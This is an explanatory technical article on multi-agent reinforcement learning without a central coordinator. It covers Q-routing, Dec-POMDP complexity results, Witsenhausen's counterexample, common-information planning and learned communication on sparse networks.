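# Multi-agent reinforcement learning on networks without a central coordinator

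## What learning without a coordinator means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error how to act in it. An agent may be a robot, a traffic signal, a power controller or a piece of software. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Many systems rely on a central computer that collects every agent's data during training and sometimes also picks every agent's actions. Without a coordinator, each agent has only its own observations and whatever its neighbours on a communication network send it.

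### Routing packets with local estimates

Computer networks provide an early and clear example. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) traces the first use of reinforcement learning for network routing to 1994, when Boyan and Littman described an algorithm called Q-routing in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*. A packet is a small bundle of data that hops from router to router until it reaches its destination, and at each hop a router has to choose which neighbour to send it to. Always taking the path with the fewest hops works well until traffic grows and queues build up on popular routes. A router can't observe queues elsewhere in the network.

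In Q-routing each router $x$ keeps a table. The entry $Q_x(d,y)$ is its estimate of how long a packet bound for destination $d$ will take if $x$ hands it to neighbour $y$, including the wait in $x$'s own queue. As soon as $x$ sends the packet, $y$ returns one number, its own best estimate for the rest of the trip:

$$t = \min_{z} Q_y(d,z)$$

where $z$ ranges over $y$'s neighbours. Router $x$ then corrects its entry:

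$$Q_x(d,y) \leftarrow Q_x(d,y) + \eta\,[\,q + s + t - Q_x(d,y)\,]$$

Here $q$ is the time the packet spent in $x$'s queue, $s$ is the time it took to cross the link, and $\eta$ is a learning rate, usually 0.5 in Boyan and Littman's experiments.

Suppose $x$'s estimate is 20 time units. The packet waits 3 units and takes 1 to cross to $y$. Router $y$ has two onward neighbours, with estimates of 10 and 14, so it returns the lower one, 10. The total, 3 + 1 + 10 = 14, is 6 below the old estimate, so with a learning rate of 0.5 router $x$ lowers its estimate by 3, to 17. If a long queue had raised the total to 30, the estimate would have risen to 25, and $x$ would have sent its next packet for $d$ through another neighbour with an estimate of, say, 22.

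Router $x$ improves its estimate before the packet arrives, using 4 units of time that it measured and 10 that a router further along the route estimated. Over many packets, good estimates spread backwards from each destination, link by link. Boyan and Littman describe this as a version of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm that runs while the network operates and measures delivery time instead of hops.

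They tested it in simulation, in most detail on an irregular grid of 36 nodes. Under light traffic, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing. Under heavy traffic, shortest-path routing soon overloaded two central nodes, which lay on 570 and 573 of the 1,260 point-to-point routes, while Q-routing learned to send some packets the long way round, across the top of the grid. With still more traffic, Q-routing became congested too. The routers adapted quickly when the experimenters cut links or switched the pattern of requests mid-run. But when traffic fell again, they never returned to the shortest paths, because a router updates only the estimate for the neighbour it uses, so an estimate that is too pessimistic can stay wrong forever.

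### States, rewards, actors and critics

In this example, the *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, which here means the packet's position and destination and, strictly, every queue in the network. The *action* is the choice of neighbour. The *reward* is minus the time the step took. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent knows to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state under a given policy, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

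Q-routing adapts Q-learning, an algorithm for a single agent that estimates a value for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one that includes a step of real experience. In the worked example it was −6, in units of time. Routing turns rewards into costs, so it takes a minimum where Q-learning takes a maximum, and it leaves out the discount. The more important change is where the numbers sit. A single learner holds both $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s',a')$ in one table. In Q-routing the second number sits in a neighbour's memory, and learning therefore needs a message.

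A router in this scheme has no separate policy, since it just picks the lowest entry. Many later algorithms split the learner in two. The *critic* estimates long-run reward, and the *actor* holds a policy $\pi$ with adjustable parameters $\psi$. After each step the critic computes a temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is its value estimate, and the actor follows it:

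$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The actor makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. It can also settle on a split, such as sending 60% of packets one way and 40% the other. Q-routing can't do this, and *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, a 2001 paper by Tao and colleagues, counts that among Q-routing's weaknesses because the best link may not have enough bandwidth for all the traffic.

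### Two models of many agents

With several agents the reward and the next state depend on the *joint action*, the list of everyone's actions at one time step. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, define a *Markov game* as a tuple

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, P, \{R^i\}, \gamma)$$

with a set of agents $\mathcal{N}$, a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that all of them observe, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each agent $i$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each joint action $a$, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent, and a discount factor. Each agent draws its action from its own policy, independently of the others, which makes the joint policy a *product policy*.

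How good one agent's policy is now depends on the other agents' policies, so the usual substitute for a best policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If all the $R^i$ are equal, the agents form a team. In a looser kind of team, the agents have different, private rewards and aim to maximise their average. No agent can compute this average from its own data, which gives the agents a reason to exchange messages.

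A Markov game assumes that everyone sees the whole state. The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, drops that assumption and describes a team with one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a longer tuple, which in the symbols of the Markov game reads

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, P, R, \{\Omega^i\}, O, H, \gamma)$$

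The agents, states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor have the same roles as before. The agents share a single reward function $R$. Each agent has a set of possible observations $\Omega^i$, the function $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, and $H$ is the number of steps before the process ends.

An agent in a Dec-POMDP chooses actions based on its *history*, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Amato points out that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses memory. The agents must also coordinate their actions without knowing what the others have observed, and complexity proofs show that this is computationally hard.

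### Who affects, who sees, who talks

Neither tuple includes a network for messages, so researchers add one where they need it. For example, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) starts from a Dec-POMDP and adds links that can change at any moment. Each agent approximates the joint observation from what agents a few hops away send it over these links.

Multi-agent learning on a network involves two graphs. The *communication graph* has an edge between two agents that can exchange messages. The *interaction graph* has an edge where one agent's state or action directly affects another's next state or reward. The two are easy to mistake for one in Q-routing, because the links that carry packets also carry the estimates. Neither graph determines which agents observe which parts of the global state.

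*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) uses the example of heating a building. Heat passes through walls, so the interaction graph links every pair of zones that share a wall. Each zone's thermometer measures only its own air, so no controller observes another zone. If the data cable runs along the corridors, two back-to-back rooms on different corridors warm each other but cannot exchange messages. Rooms on the same corridor can exchange messages even when a stairwell separates them and they share no wall.

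*Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions* (Jing, Bai and colleagues, 2022) splits the interaction graph into one graph for states and one for rewards. In its example of nine warehouses that ship goods to one another, only three observe another warehouse's stock, and each of these has a neighbour that receives goods but never sends any. Separating the graphs helps the agents learn. The edges show that a change at warehouse 1 can spread only to warehouses 2, 3 and 4, so a learner at warehouse 1 can ignore the rewards of the other five.

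### Three regimes and one slippery phrase

Algorithms differ in what information each agent can use, and when. A fully centralised system has one controller that gathers all observations and picks the joint action. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) pools data while the agents learn, typically in a simulator, and then each agent acts on its own observations. *Decentralised training and execution* (DTE) restricts an agent to its own data and any messages it receives, both while it learns and while it acts.

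| | Sees the global state? | Sees the others' actions? | Sees the others' rewards? | May exchange messages while learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised | The controller has everything that any agent observes | Yes, the controller picks them | Yes | Yes, through the controller |
| CTDE | In training, often; when acting, no | In training, yes; when acting, no | In training, yes; when acting, no | Yes, through the central trainer |
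| DTE | Usually not, though some papers assume it | Usually not, though some papers assume it | No, except where the team has one shared reward | With neighbours only, or not at all |

A centralised controller knows what every agent knows, but it has to choose among all their joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million. Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) the most common of the three approaches, but it needs a separate training phase. Agents that have to learn while operating, with no simulator and no earlier chance to pool data, can only use decentralised training and execution (DTE).

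Even decentralized training and execution (DTE) can depend on a centrally computed signal. In Amato's version, each learner sees no other agent's actions or observations, but it does receive the team's joint reward at every step. A simulator can easily provide that reward, but in a road network someone would have to add up the delays at every junction and broadcast the total.

Federated reinforcement learning is mostly not decentralised, because a server coordinates the agents. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a scheme in which agents keep their raw data private by storing it locally and send model parameters to a server, which typically averages them and sends the result back.

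The phrase "fully decentralised" causes more trouble, because authors give different answers to the table's four questions under the same name:

- Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, let every agent see the global state and the joint action. Only the rewards are private, and neighbours exchange messages.
- Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, forbid any exchange of information in training or execution, and set networked agents aside as a different topic. Their equations nevertheless give each agent the global state.
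- Rogalski and Welikala (2026), in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, forbid exchange as well, and their agents see only the part of the network around them.

Rogalski and Welikala write that fully decentralised methods lack convergence guarantees, while the 2018 paper claims such guarantees for its fully decentralised algorithms. Both statements can be true because they concern different problems. *Independent learning* is a better name for decentralised training in which agents exchange no messages and each treats the others as part of the environment.

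### When the other learners are the environment

Independent learning has an obvious appeal, since any single-agent algorithm will do. The difficulty is that the other agents don't hold still. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their joint policy. The transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces are then, in the notation of Jiang and colleagues,

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$$

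The physics $P$ may be constant, but $\pi_{-i}$ changes whenever the others learn, and $P_i$ changes with it. This is *non-stationarity*.

Suppose two routers can each send packets through a central link or around the edge, and a packet crosses the central link without delay only if the other router isn't using it. When the second router uses the link 20% of the time, the first finds it clear 80% of the time. If the second learns to use it 70% of the time, the same action by the first succeeds only 30% of the time, even though the physical network hasn't changed.

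The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it no longer applies. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it records how teammates used to behave. If the others froze their policies, agent $i$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem again, so agents could take turns learning. But someone would have to announce whose turn it is, as Amato notes, and this would require a coordinator.

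Another possible remedy is optimism, where an agent raises its estimate after a good outcome and ignores bad ones, assuming that a teammate's experiments caused them. Amato reports that one such method, distributed Q-learning, reaches the optimum if every agent sees the full state and the environment has no randomness of its own. If the environment is random, the estimates become far too optimistic, because an agent that can't see its teammates' actions can't tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck.

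Accurate estimates would not be enough either. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. If each agent's teammate goes left half the time and right half the time, both directions have the same expected reward. Agents that break the tie with separate coin flips will choose different directions half the time.

Boyan and Littman ran into non-stationarity in their routers. The standard way to correct stale estimates is to try actions at random, but randomly routed packets lengthen queues for everybody, which "actually changes the problem the learners are trying to solve." So they tried a variant called "full echo", in which a router asks all its neighbours for their current estimates before every decision, over a separate channel. At low traffic this removed the inefficiencies and matched shortest-path routing. At high traffic it did worse than plain Q-routing.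 Better information and quicker reactions made the whole network less stable, because the routers kept switching most of the cross-network traffic between two bottlenecks, one in the centre and one at the top. This is only one small simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that more communication always helps.

Zhang, Yang and Başar say that independent learning can perform satisfactorily in experiments, even though it may fail to converge in theory.

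### Why do without a coordinator at all?

Agents sometimes have to learn without a central controller because none exists or installing one would cost too much. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give sensor networks and intelligent transport systems as examples. Where a controller is possible, it would receive messages from every agent, so its load would grow with the network, and it would be an obvious target for attackers. Delay is also a problem, because a router can't wait for a distant machine to study its queue. Privacy is another reason to avoid a controller, since firms or households may be willing to share a parameter but not their rewards or raw records. These reasons are weaker where a good simulator is available, as in video games and much of robotics. Central training is easy in those settings, so DTE has to be justified by scale or by the need to learn after deployment.

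Evidence about such agents comes from proofs, benchmark experiments, simulations, and field tests and observations of deployed agents. A proof covers every problem that meets its assumptions, but it may assume a view of the global state that no real router has. Benchmark experiments compare algorithms on identical tasks, often computer games, where a central coordinator could have been used. Simulations of power grids and road traffic include more of the physics, but only the effects their programmers thought to include, and Boyan and Littman conceded that their simulations were "not fully realistic" as models of telecommunication networks. Field tests and observations include real delays and breakdowns, but researchers can't rerun the same rush hour with a different controller.

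## Complexity proofs: the cost of private observations and what sharing restores

An agent in a Dec-POMDP needs a plan for every sequence of observations that it might see, and the number of sequences grows fast. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations. At the first step it has seen nothing, so it has one possible history. At the second step it has two, then four, then eight. Over a horizon of $H$ steps this adds up to

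$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{H-1} = 2^H - 1$$

histories. The agent's own past actions add nothing to the count, because a deterministic policy already fixes them. The policy assigns one of two actions to each history, so the agent has $2^{2^H-1}$ deterministic policies. At $H = 5$ that is $2^{31}$, a little over two billion. Two such agents have $2^{62}$ joint policies. At $H = 10$ one agent alone has $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits.

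A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A road map contains an enormous number of routes, yet a navigation program finds the shortest one in moments. Complexity proofs establish whether any method could avoid searching through the candidates.

### Two agents are enough

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve the worst cases. P contains the problems solvable in time polynomial in the input size. PSPACE contains those solvable with polynomial memory and any amount of time. NEXP contains problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

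In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; journal version 2002) studied Dec-POMDPs whose horizon is smaller than their number of states. They proved that deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. The same problem is P-complete for a single agent that sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial observations.

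No polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists, because P and NEXP are provably different classes. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time, whereas exact algorithms for a single agent need exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to fill an $n$ by $n$ grid with tiles of given types, following rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the game, the environment draws two cells at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows one cell to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell. If both agents drew the same cell, their tiles must match. If they drew neighbouring cells, their tiles must obey the rules. An agent that drew the top left corner must name a particular tile. The agents receive 0 if they pass these checks and −1 if they fail. They can be sure of receiving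 0 only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. With $n = 1{,}024$, the environment can draw both cells in 40 steps, but the tiling has more than a million cells.

An agent that saw both cells could easily win this game by naming any two tiles that fit together. The agents need a complete tiling only because neither knows which cell the other drew.

Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem stays NEXP-complete even with a third agent that sees the full state but has only one action and no way to pass on what it sees.

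These proofs concern planning, where the designer knows all the probabilities. Learning the best policy can't be easier, since anyone who knows the model can simulate it and run a learning algorithm on the simulation. Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in the worst case either, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) cite in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. These are all worst-case results, meaning that every fast algorithm fails on some instances, but a particular warehouse or road network may not be one of them.

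### No common belief to plan with

A single agent with a noisy sensor can compress its history into a *belief*, which is a probability for each state, and choose its action from the belief alone. An algorithm can then work backwards from the last step and compute the best action for each belief rather than for each history.

Two agents with different observations have different beliefs. Suppose the state is "left" or "right" with equal probability, and each agent gets an independent reading that is correct 80% of the time. If agent 1 reads "left" and agent 2 reads "right", each assigns 80% probability to the state it read. Anyone who saw both readings would assign 50% to each state.

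Agent 1 can't plan with its own belief alone, because the outcome also depends on agent 2's action, which is based on a reading agent 1 hasn't seen. Agent 1 can calculate that agent 2 also read "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But to predict agent 2's action, it needs agent 2's policy, and a good policy for agent 2 depends on agent 1's. After ten readings, agent 1 must allow for 1,024 possible sequences of readings by agent 2.

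A designer who knows the model can get around this by tracking an *occupancy state*, a joint probability distribution over the state and all agents' histories. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this as an exact reduction to a problem with a single decision-maker. He warns that it is a planning tool, because updating the distribution requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner doesn't have.

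### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Private information also changes what an action is for. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem in which two controllers act once each. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, write it in a form close to this:

$$X_1 = X_0 + U_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + V, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + U_2$$

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,k^2 U_1^2 + X_2^2\,]$$

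The two controllers aim to bring the final value $X_2$ close to zero. Controller 1 observes the random starting value $X_0$ exactly, but its push $U_1$ adds to the cost $J$. Controller 2 can push without adding to $J$, but it observes $X_1$ only through the noise $V$. If controller 2 also observed $X_0$ exactly, controller 1 could do nothing, controller 2 could cancel $X_0$, and $J$ would be zero.

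The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. A linear rule is optimal for such problems when a single controller remembers all its past observations, but it isn't optimal here. Take $k = 0.2$, with a standard deviation of 5 for $X_0$ and 1 for the noise. If controller 1 pushes in proportion to $X_0$, the lowest achievable cost is 0.96. If it instead pushes the state to +5 when $X_0$ is positive and to −5 otherwise, the pushes cost about 0.40 on average. Controller 2 then has to distinguish only two values, ten units apart, through noise of about one unit, so it almost always identifies the right value and cancels the state. The total cost is still about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rule.

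Controller 1 has no channel to controller 2, so it uses the state to send a message. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) uses the same example to illustrate how decentralised control differs from classical control. The controllers don't have the same information at each moment, and information that one of them had may be unavailable later.

Even the two-stage problem has no known closed-form solution. Zhu and Başar extend it to a chain in which each controller sees a noisy version of the state its predecessor left, and has to decode that signal and encode a new one with the same action. They restrict the signalling controllers to linear rules to make the chain tractable. Even with this restriction, they found three local minima numerically for a chain of three, so a gradient-based learner could stop at a poor one.

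### Messages at a price and messages for free

Goldman and Zilberstein added messages to the Dec-POMDP, with a penalty for communicating. In their example, two rovers on a grid try to meet as soon as possible, and each knows only its own position. After every move, a rover can either stay silent or incur the penalty for an exchange that tells both rovers the full state. For the classes of problem they studied, this option did not lower the worst-case complexity.

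If the penalty for sending a message exceeds any reward the message could bring, the best policy is to send none, and the agents face the original problem without communication. Problems with message penalties therefore include every problem without communication as a special case, so they are at least as hard in the worst case.

If sending messages carries no penalty and the agents' observations together determine the state, the agents should share all their observations at every step. Each agent then knows the state, and the problem is P-complete. This doesn't contradict the previous result, which covers every possible message penalty, while this one requires the penalty to be zero. If the pooled observations leave some doubt about the state, the team is equivalent to a single agent with partial observations.

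| What the agents know when they act | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| All see the state, or exchange free messages that reveal it | P-complete |
| All have the same partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Each has private observations and sends no messages | NEXP-complete |
| Each has private observations and can buy messages at any price | NEXP-complete |
| Observations together reveal the state, and no agent affects another's movements or observations | NP-complete, with or without priced messages |

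The last row applies to rovers that move independently but share a goal. NP contains problems whose solutions are short and quick to check. If the rovers have only one possible meeting point and every move has the same cost, the complexity drops to P, because each rover can plan its own lowest-cost route.

Even a problem in P can be impractical to solve when there are many agents. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input is a table with an entry for every joint action, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

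Goldman and Zilberstein also show that if the agents' pooled observations reveal the state and every message costs the same, sending the latest observation is as good as sending anything else. However, their model assumes that messages arrive instantly, and it does not include a network.

### Planning from what everyone knows

Most real teams share some of their information but not all of it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gave a general method for such teams, now known as the common-information approach. *Common information* is the part of the history of observations and actions that every agent knows.

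The smallest example has two controllers that each act once. Both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A controller's rule maps each of the four combinations of bits to an action, so a controller has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256. Because both controllers see the shared bit, its two values can be handled separately. For each value, a controller needs only a rule for its private bit, and there are four of those. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs per value, or 32 pairs to check instead of 256.

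For problems with many steps the method goes as follows.

1. Split what each agent knows at time $t$ into the shared history $C_t$, which every agent has, and a private remainder, which consists of its current observation and anything else that it hasn't yet shared.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only $C_t$. It can't tell an agent which action to take, because it doesn't know what the agent sees. It can issue a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private remainder to an action, such as "if your queue is longer than ten, use the northern link".
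3. Give the coordinator a belief about the global state and all the private remainders, based on $C_t$ and its own past prescriptions. The team problem is now an ordinary problem for a single agent with partial observations. Its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents newly share.
4. Work backwards from the last step to find the best prescriptions for each belief.
5. Remove the coordinator. Every agent has $C_t$ and knows the coordinator's strategy, so each can compute the prescriptions itself and apply its own.

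Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy of the real team corresponds to a strategy of the imaginary coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. Planning through the coordinator therefore doesn't worsen the best result the team can achieve, and it restores a belief that all the agents can plan with. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists older variants for particular cases, such as teams that share everything at fixed intervals.

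The difficulty is now in choosing the prescriptions. An agent with $m$ possible private remainders and two actions has $2^m$ prescriptions at each step. If the agents share nothing, $m$ grows exponentially with time and the method saves nothing. The method helps when $m$ stays small.

### Relays turn distance into delay

Suppose that at every step each agent on a communication graph sends its neighbours everything it has learned since the last step, including what other agents have sent it. An observation made at time $t$ reaches agents one hop away at $t+1$ and agents two hops away at $t+2$. It reaches every agent by $t+D$, where $D$ is the *diameter* of the graph, the largest number of hops between any two agents. So at time $t$ every agent knows everything that happened up to time $t-D$.

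This is what control theorists call delayed sharing, with a delay equal to the diameter. In the version of Nayyar and colleagues, each agent's private remainder consists of its last $D$ observations and last $D-1$ actions. With $|\Omega|$ possible observations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, that allows

$$|\Omega|^{D}\,|\mathcal{A}|^{D-1}$$

combinations. If prescriptions are deterministic, an agent can reconstruct its recent actions from its observations, which leaves $|\Omega|^D$. Here is what this means for sixteen agents with two observations and two actions each:

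| Communication graph | Diameter | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Star | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 6 | 64 | $2^{64}$ |
| Ring | 8 | 256 | $2^{256}$ |
| Line | 15 | 32,768 | $2^{32{,}768}$ |

The star and the line both have fifteen links. The star's delay is short because every message passes through the hub, which makes the hub nearly a central coordinator.

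For simplicity, the calculation behind the table assumes that agents don't use relayed data until every agent has it. In a relay network, data from near neighbours arrives before data from distant agents. Using it on arrival can only improve the best achievable policy, but it makes the private remainder larger. Relaying everything also takes bandwidth, since a single message may have to contain new data from nearly every agent in the network.

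A one-step delay in sharing information is much easier to handle than a two-step delay. In the early 1970s Witsenhausen asserted that controllers with delayed sharing could first estimate the state from the shared data and then choose actions based on that estimate. Varaiya and Walrand refuted this with a counterexample. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) works through it, using two team members, three time steps, a two-step delay and only two decisions that matter. *Optimal Decentralized Control with Asymmetric One-Step Delayed Information Sharing* (2013) notes that Witsenhausen's claim fails whenever the delay exceeds one step, and that Nayyar and colleagues solved the general case only much later. In their solution, the coordinator needs a belief about both the state and the information agents have not yet shared, and this belief can depend on the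 agents' earlier prescriptions.

### Fast enough to learn?

Sharing more information doesn't by itself make planning tractable. As agents keep less information private, their shared history grows, and the planner has to consider every shared history that could occur. Liu and Zhang (2023) prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that if the agents forget nothing, the number of possible shared histories times the number of possible combinations of private information is at least $(OA)^{h-1}$ at step $h$, where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. This bound grows exponentially with $h$, however the agents divide their information between shared and private.

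Liu and Zhang therefore let the agents forget old shared data and keep a recent window. This is safe only if recent observations say enough about the present state. Their condition, *γ-observability*, requires that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state,

$$\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\|_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\,\|b - b'\|_1$$

where $\mathbb{O}$ is the matrix of observation probabilities. In words, if two beliefs about the state differ, they must lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agents will observe. A sensor that shows the true state with probability γ and a random one otherwise satisfies the condition. It applies to all the agents' observations together, so a single agent may still see very little.

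They also assume that beliefs based on the common information don't depend on the policies that the agents used earlier. This lets the planner work backwards without having to enumerate past policies. Five sharing patterns satisfy it:

- All agents share everything at once.
- All agents share everything after one step.
- One of two agents shares its observations at once and the other after one step, and both know all past actions.
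- Only one agent's actions affect the state. That agent shares at once, and the others share after a fixed delay.
- No agent's actions affect the state, and all share their observations after a fixed delay.

For these patterns, and under γ-observability, Liu and Zhang obtain planning and learning algorithms that run in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The fixed delay may grow with the logarithm of the horizon. With only observability or only sharing, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

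The bound on time and samples for learning is

$$(AO)^{\,C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}}\;\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Consider a tiny problem with two agents, two actions and two observations each, ten states and ten steps, and set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Even with $C = 1$, the exponent is about 144 and the bound about $10^{173}$. The algorithm may need far less than this, but the theorem doesn't promise it. The result matters because it shows that the exponential dependence on the horizon is avoidable, and nobody should read it as a recipe for a traffic network.

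The algorithm finds only an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which a team can still do badly. To find the best joint policy, the planner must choose the agents' prescriptions jointly at every step, which is NP-hard even for two agents. Liu and Zhang make this tractable by assuming extra structure. When all agents share information after one step, the assumptions are separate local states, separate observations and a reward that is a sum of local rewards. These assumptions in effect remove all edges from the interaction graph, so the agents have little left to coordinate.

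It is also unclear how decentralised the learning is. The algorithm estimates how the information agents keep private is distributed given the shared history, so whoever runs it needs data from every agent. If all agents share everything after one step, each could in principle run an identical copy of the algorithm with the same random numbers. If they share less, someone has to collect the data.

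### Learning what to share

So far a fixed protocol has determined who shares what. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, March 2026) also lets the agents choose what to share. Experimenters had already trained neural networks to produce messages, but there was little theory to explain when this should work. At each step of the 2026 model, the agents first share whatever the protocol requires, then decide which further items from their private histories to share, at a cost, and then act. They aim to maximise total reward minus communication costs.

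The paper's central condition is that the information structure be *quasi-classical*, which control theorists also call "partially nested". This means that whenever one agent's action influences what another agent later knows, the other agent also has the information on which the first one acted. Witsenhausen's problem violates this condition because controller 1's push affects what controller 2 sees, but controller 2 doesn't know $X_0$. Because controller 2 lacked this information, it was worthwhile to use the state as a signal.

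Liu and colleagues prove that, even with observability, finding a near-optimal team policy is PSPACE-hard if the fixed protocol leaves the information structure non-classical. Intuitively, when extra messages are heavily penalized, the agents can't use them to make up for a bad protocol. This resembles Goldman and Zilberstein's argument about such penalties.

Even a quasi-classical team can create new difficulties for itself by communicating. Liu and colleagues identify three ways, and prove a hardness result for each:

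- **Choosing what to send on the basis of private data.** The choice itself then becomes a signal, and finding the best policy is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues therefore let this choice depend only on the common information. The items sent can still be private ones.
- **Sharing actions that had no effect on the state.** Such an action was harmless while nobody knew of it. Once the agent shares it, it can influence the others, who may not know why the agent took it. This too makes the problem NP-hard.
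- **Teammates who can't sense an action's effects.** If the other agents' observations don't distinguish between different beliefs about the state, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

With all three excluded, the agents' extra messages preserve the quasi-classical structure. Liu and colleagues then split each step into a communication step and an action step, and add the actions of influential agents to the shared history. This makes beliefs independent of past policies, so the earlier method, which uses a limited window of memory, applies again. They prove quasi-polynomial bounds for planning and learning under eight sharing protocols, some of which the 2023 theory does not cover. Most of these protocols still need extra structure to make choosing prescriptions at each step tractable.

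They also ran the algorithm on two small benchmarks, with 20 random seeds and a fixed protocol of sharing after one step. In Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Over ten steps, the agents scored 3.31 without extra messages. When each item sent in an extra message deducted 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 from the score, the net score rose to 3.37, 3.51 and 3.69, respectively. With full sharing and no deduction, it was 3.87.

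In Grid3x3, where two robots try to meet on a grid of nine cells, cheap messages also raised the ten-step score from 0.73 to 1.03, but full sharing scored only 0.15. Agents can ignore extra information, so it can't lower the best achievable score. The learning algorithm must therefore have handled the larger shared history badly. Boyan and Littman's routers also did worse with fuller information under heavy traffic, though for a different reason.

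### What a sparse graph breaks

Liu and Zhang define common information as information available to every agent. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that shares an item shares it with all the others. On a sparse communication graph, when an agent sends an item to its neighbour, only those two agents know it, so for a while the item is neither private nor common.

The theorems assume that the team is quasi-classical and that shared data become available to every agent at the same time. Three agents in a line cannot satisfy both assumptions if each agent's action affects its neighbours' next states and messages travel one hop per step. One step after agent 1 acts, its action affects agent 2, which also receives agent 1's data. Agent 3 is affected indirectly a step later, when the same data reach it. The data arrive as soon as the action has an effect, so the team is quasi-classical,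 but agent 2 has the data a step before agent 3. If agent 2 waits to use the data until agent 3 has them too, all shared data are common, but agent 2 is affected by the action before it can use the information behind that action. The team is then no longer quasi-classical, and the hardness result for non-classical teams applies.

Unreliable links make it harder to apply the common-information method, which needs a sharing protocol that all the agents know in advance. If links drop messages at random, an agent can't tell which items have reached all the others, so it doesn't know what the common information is.

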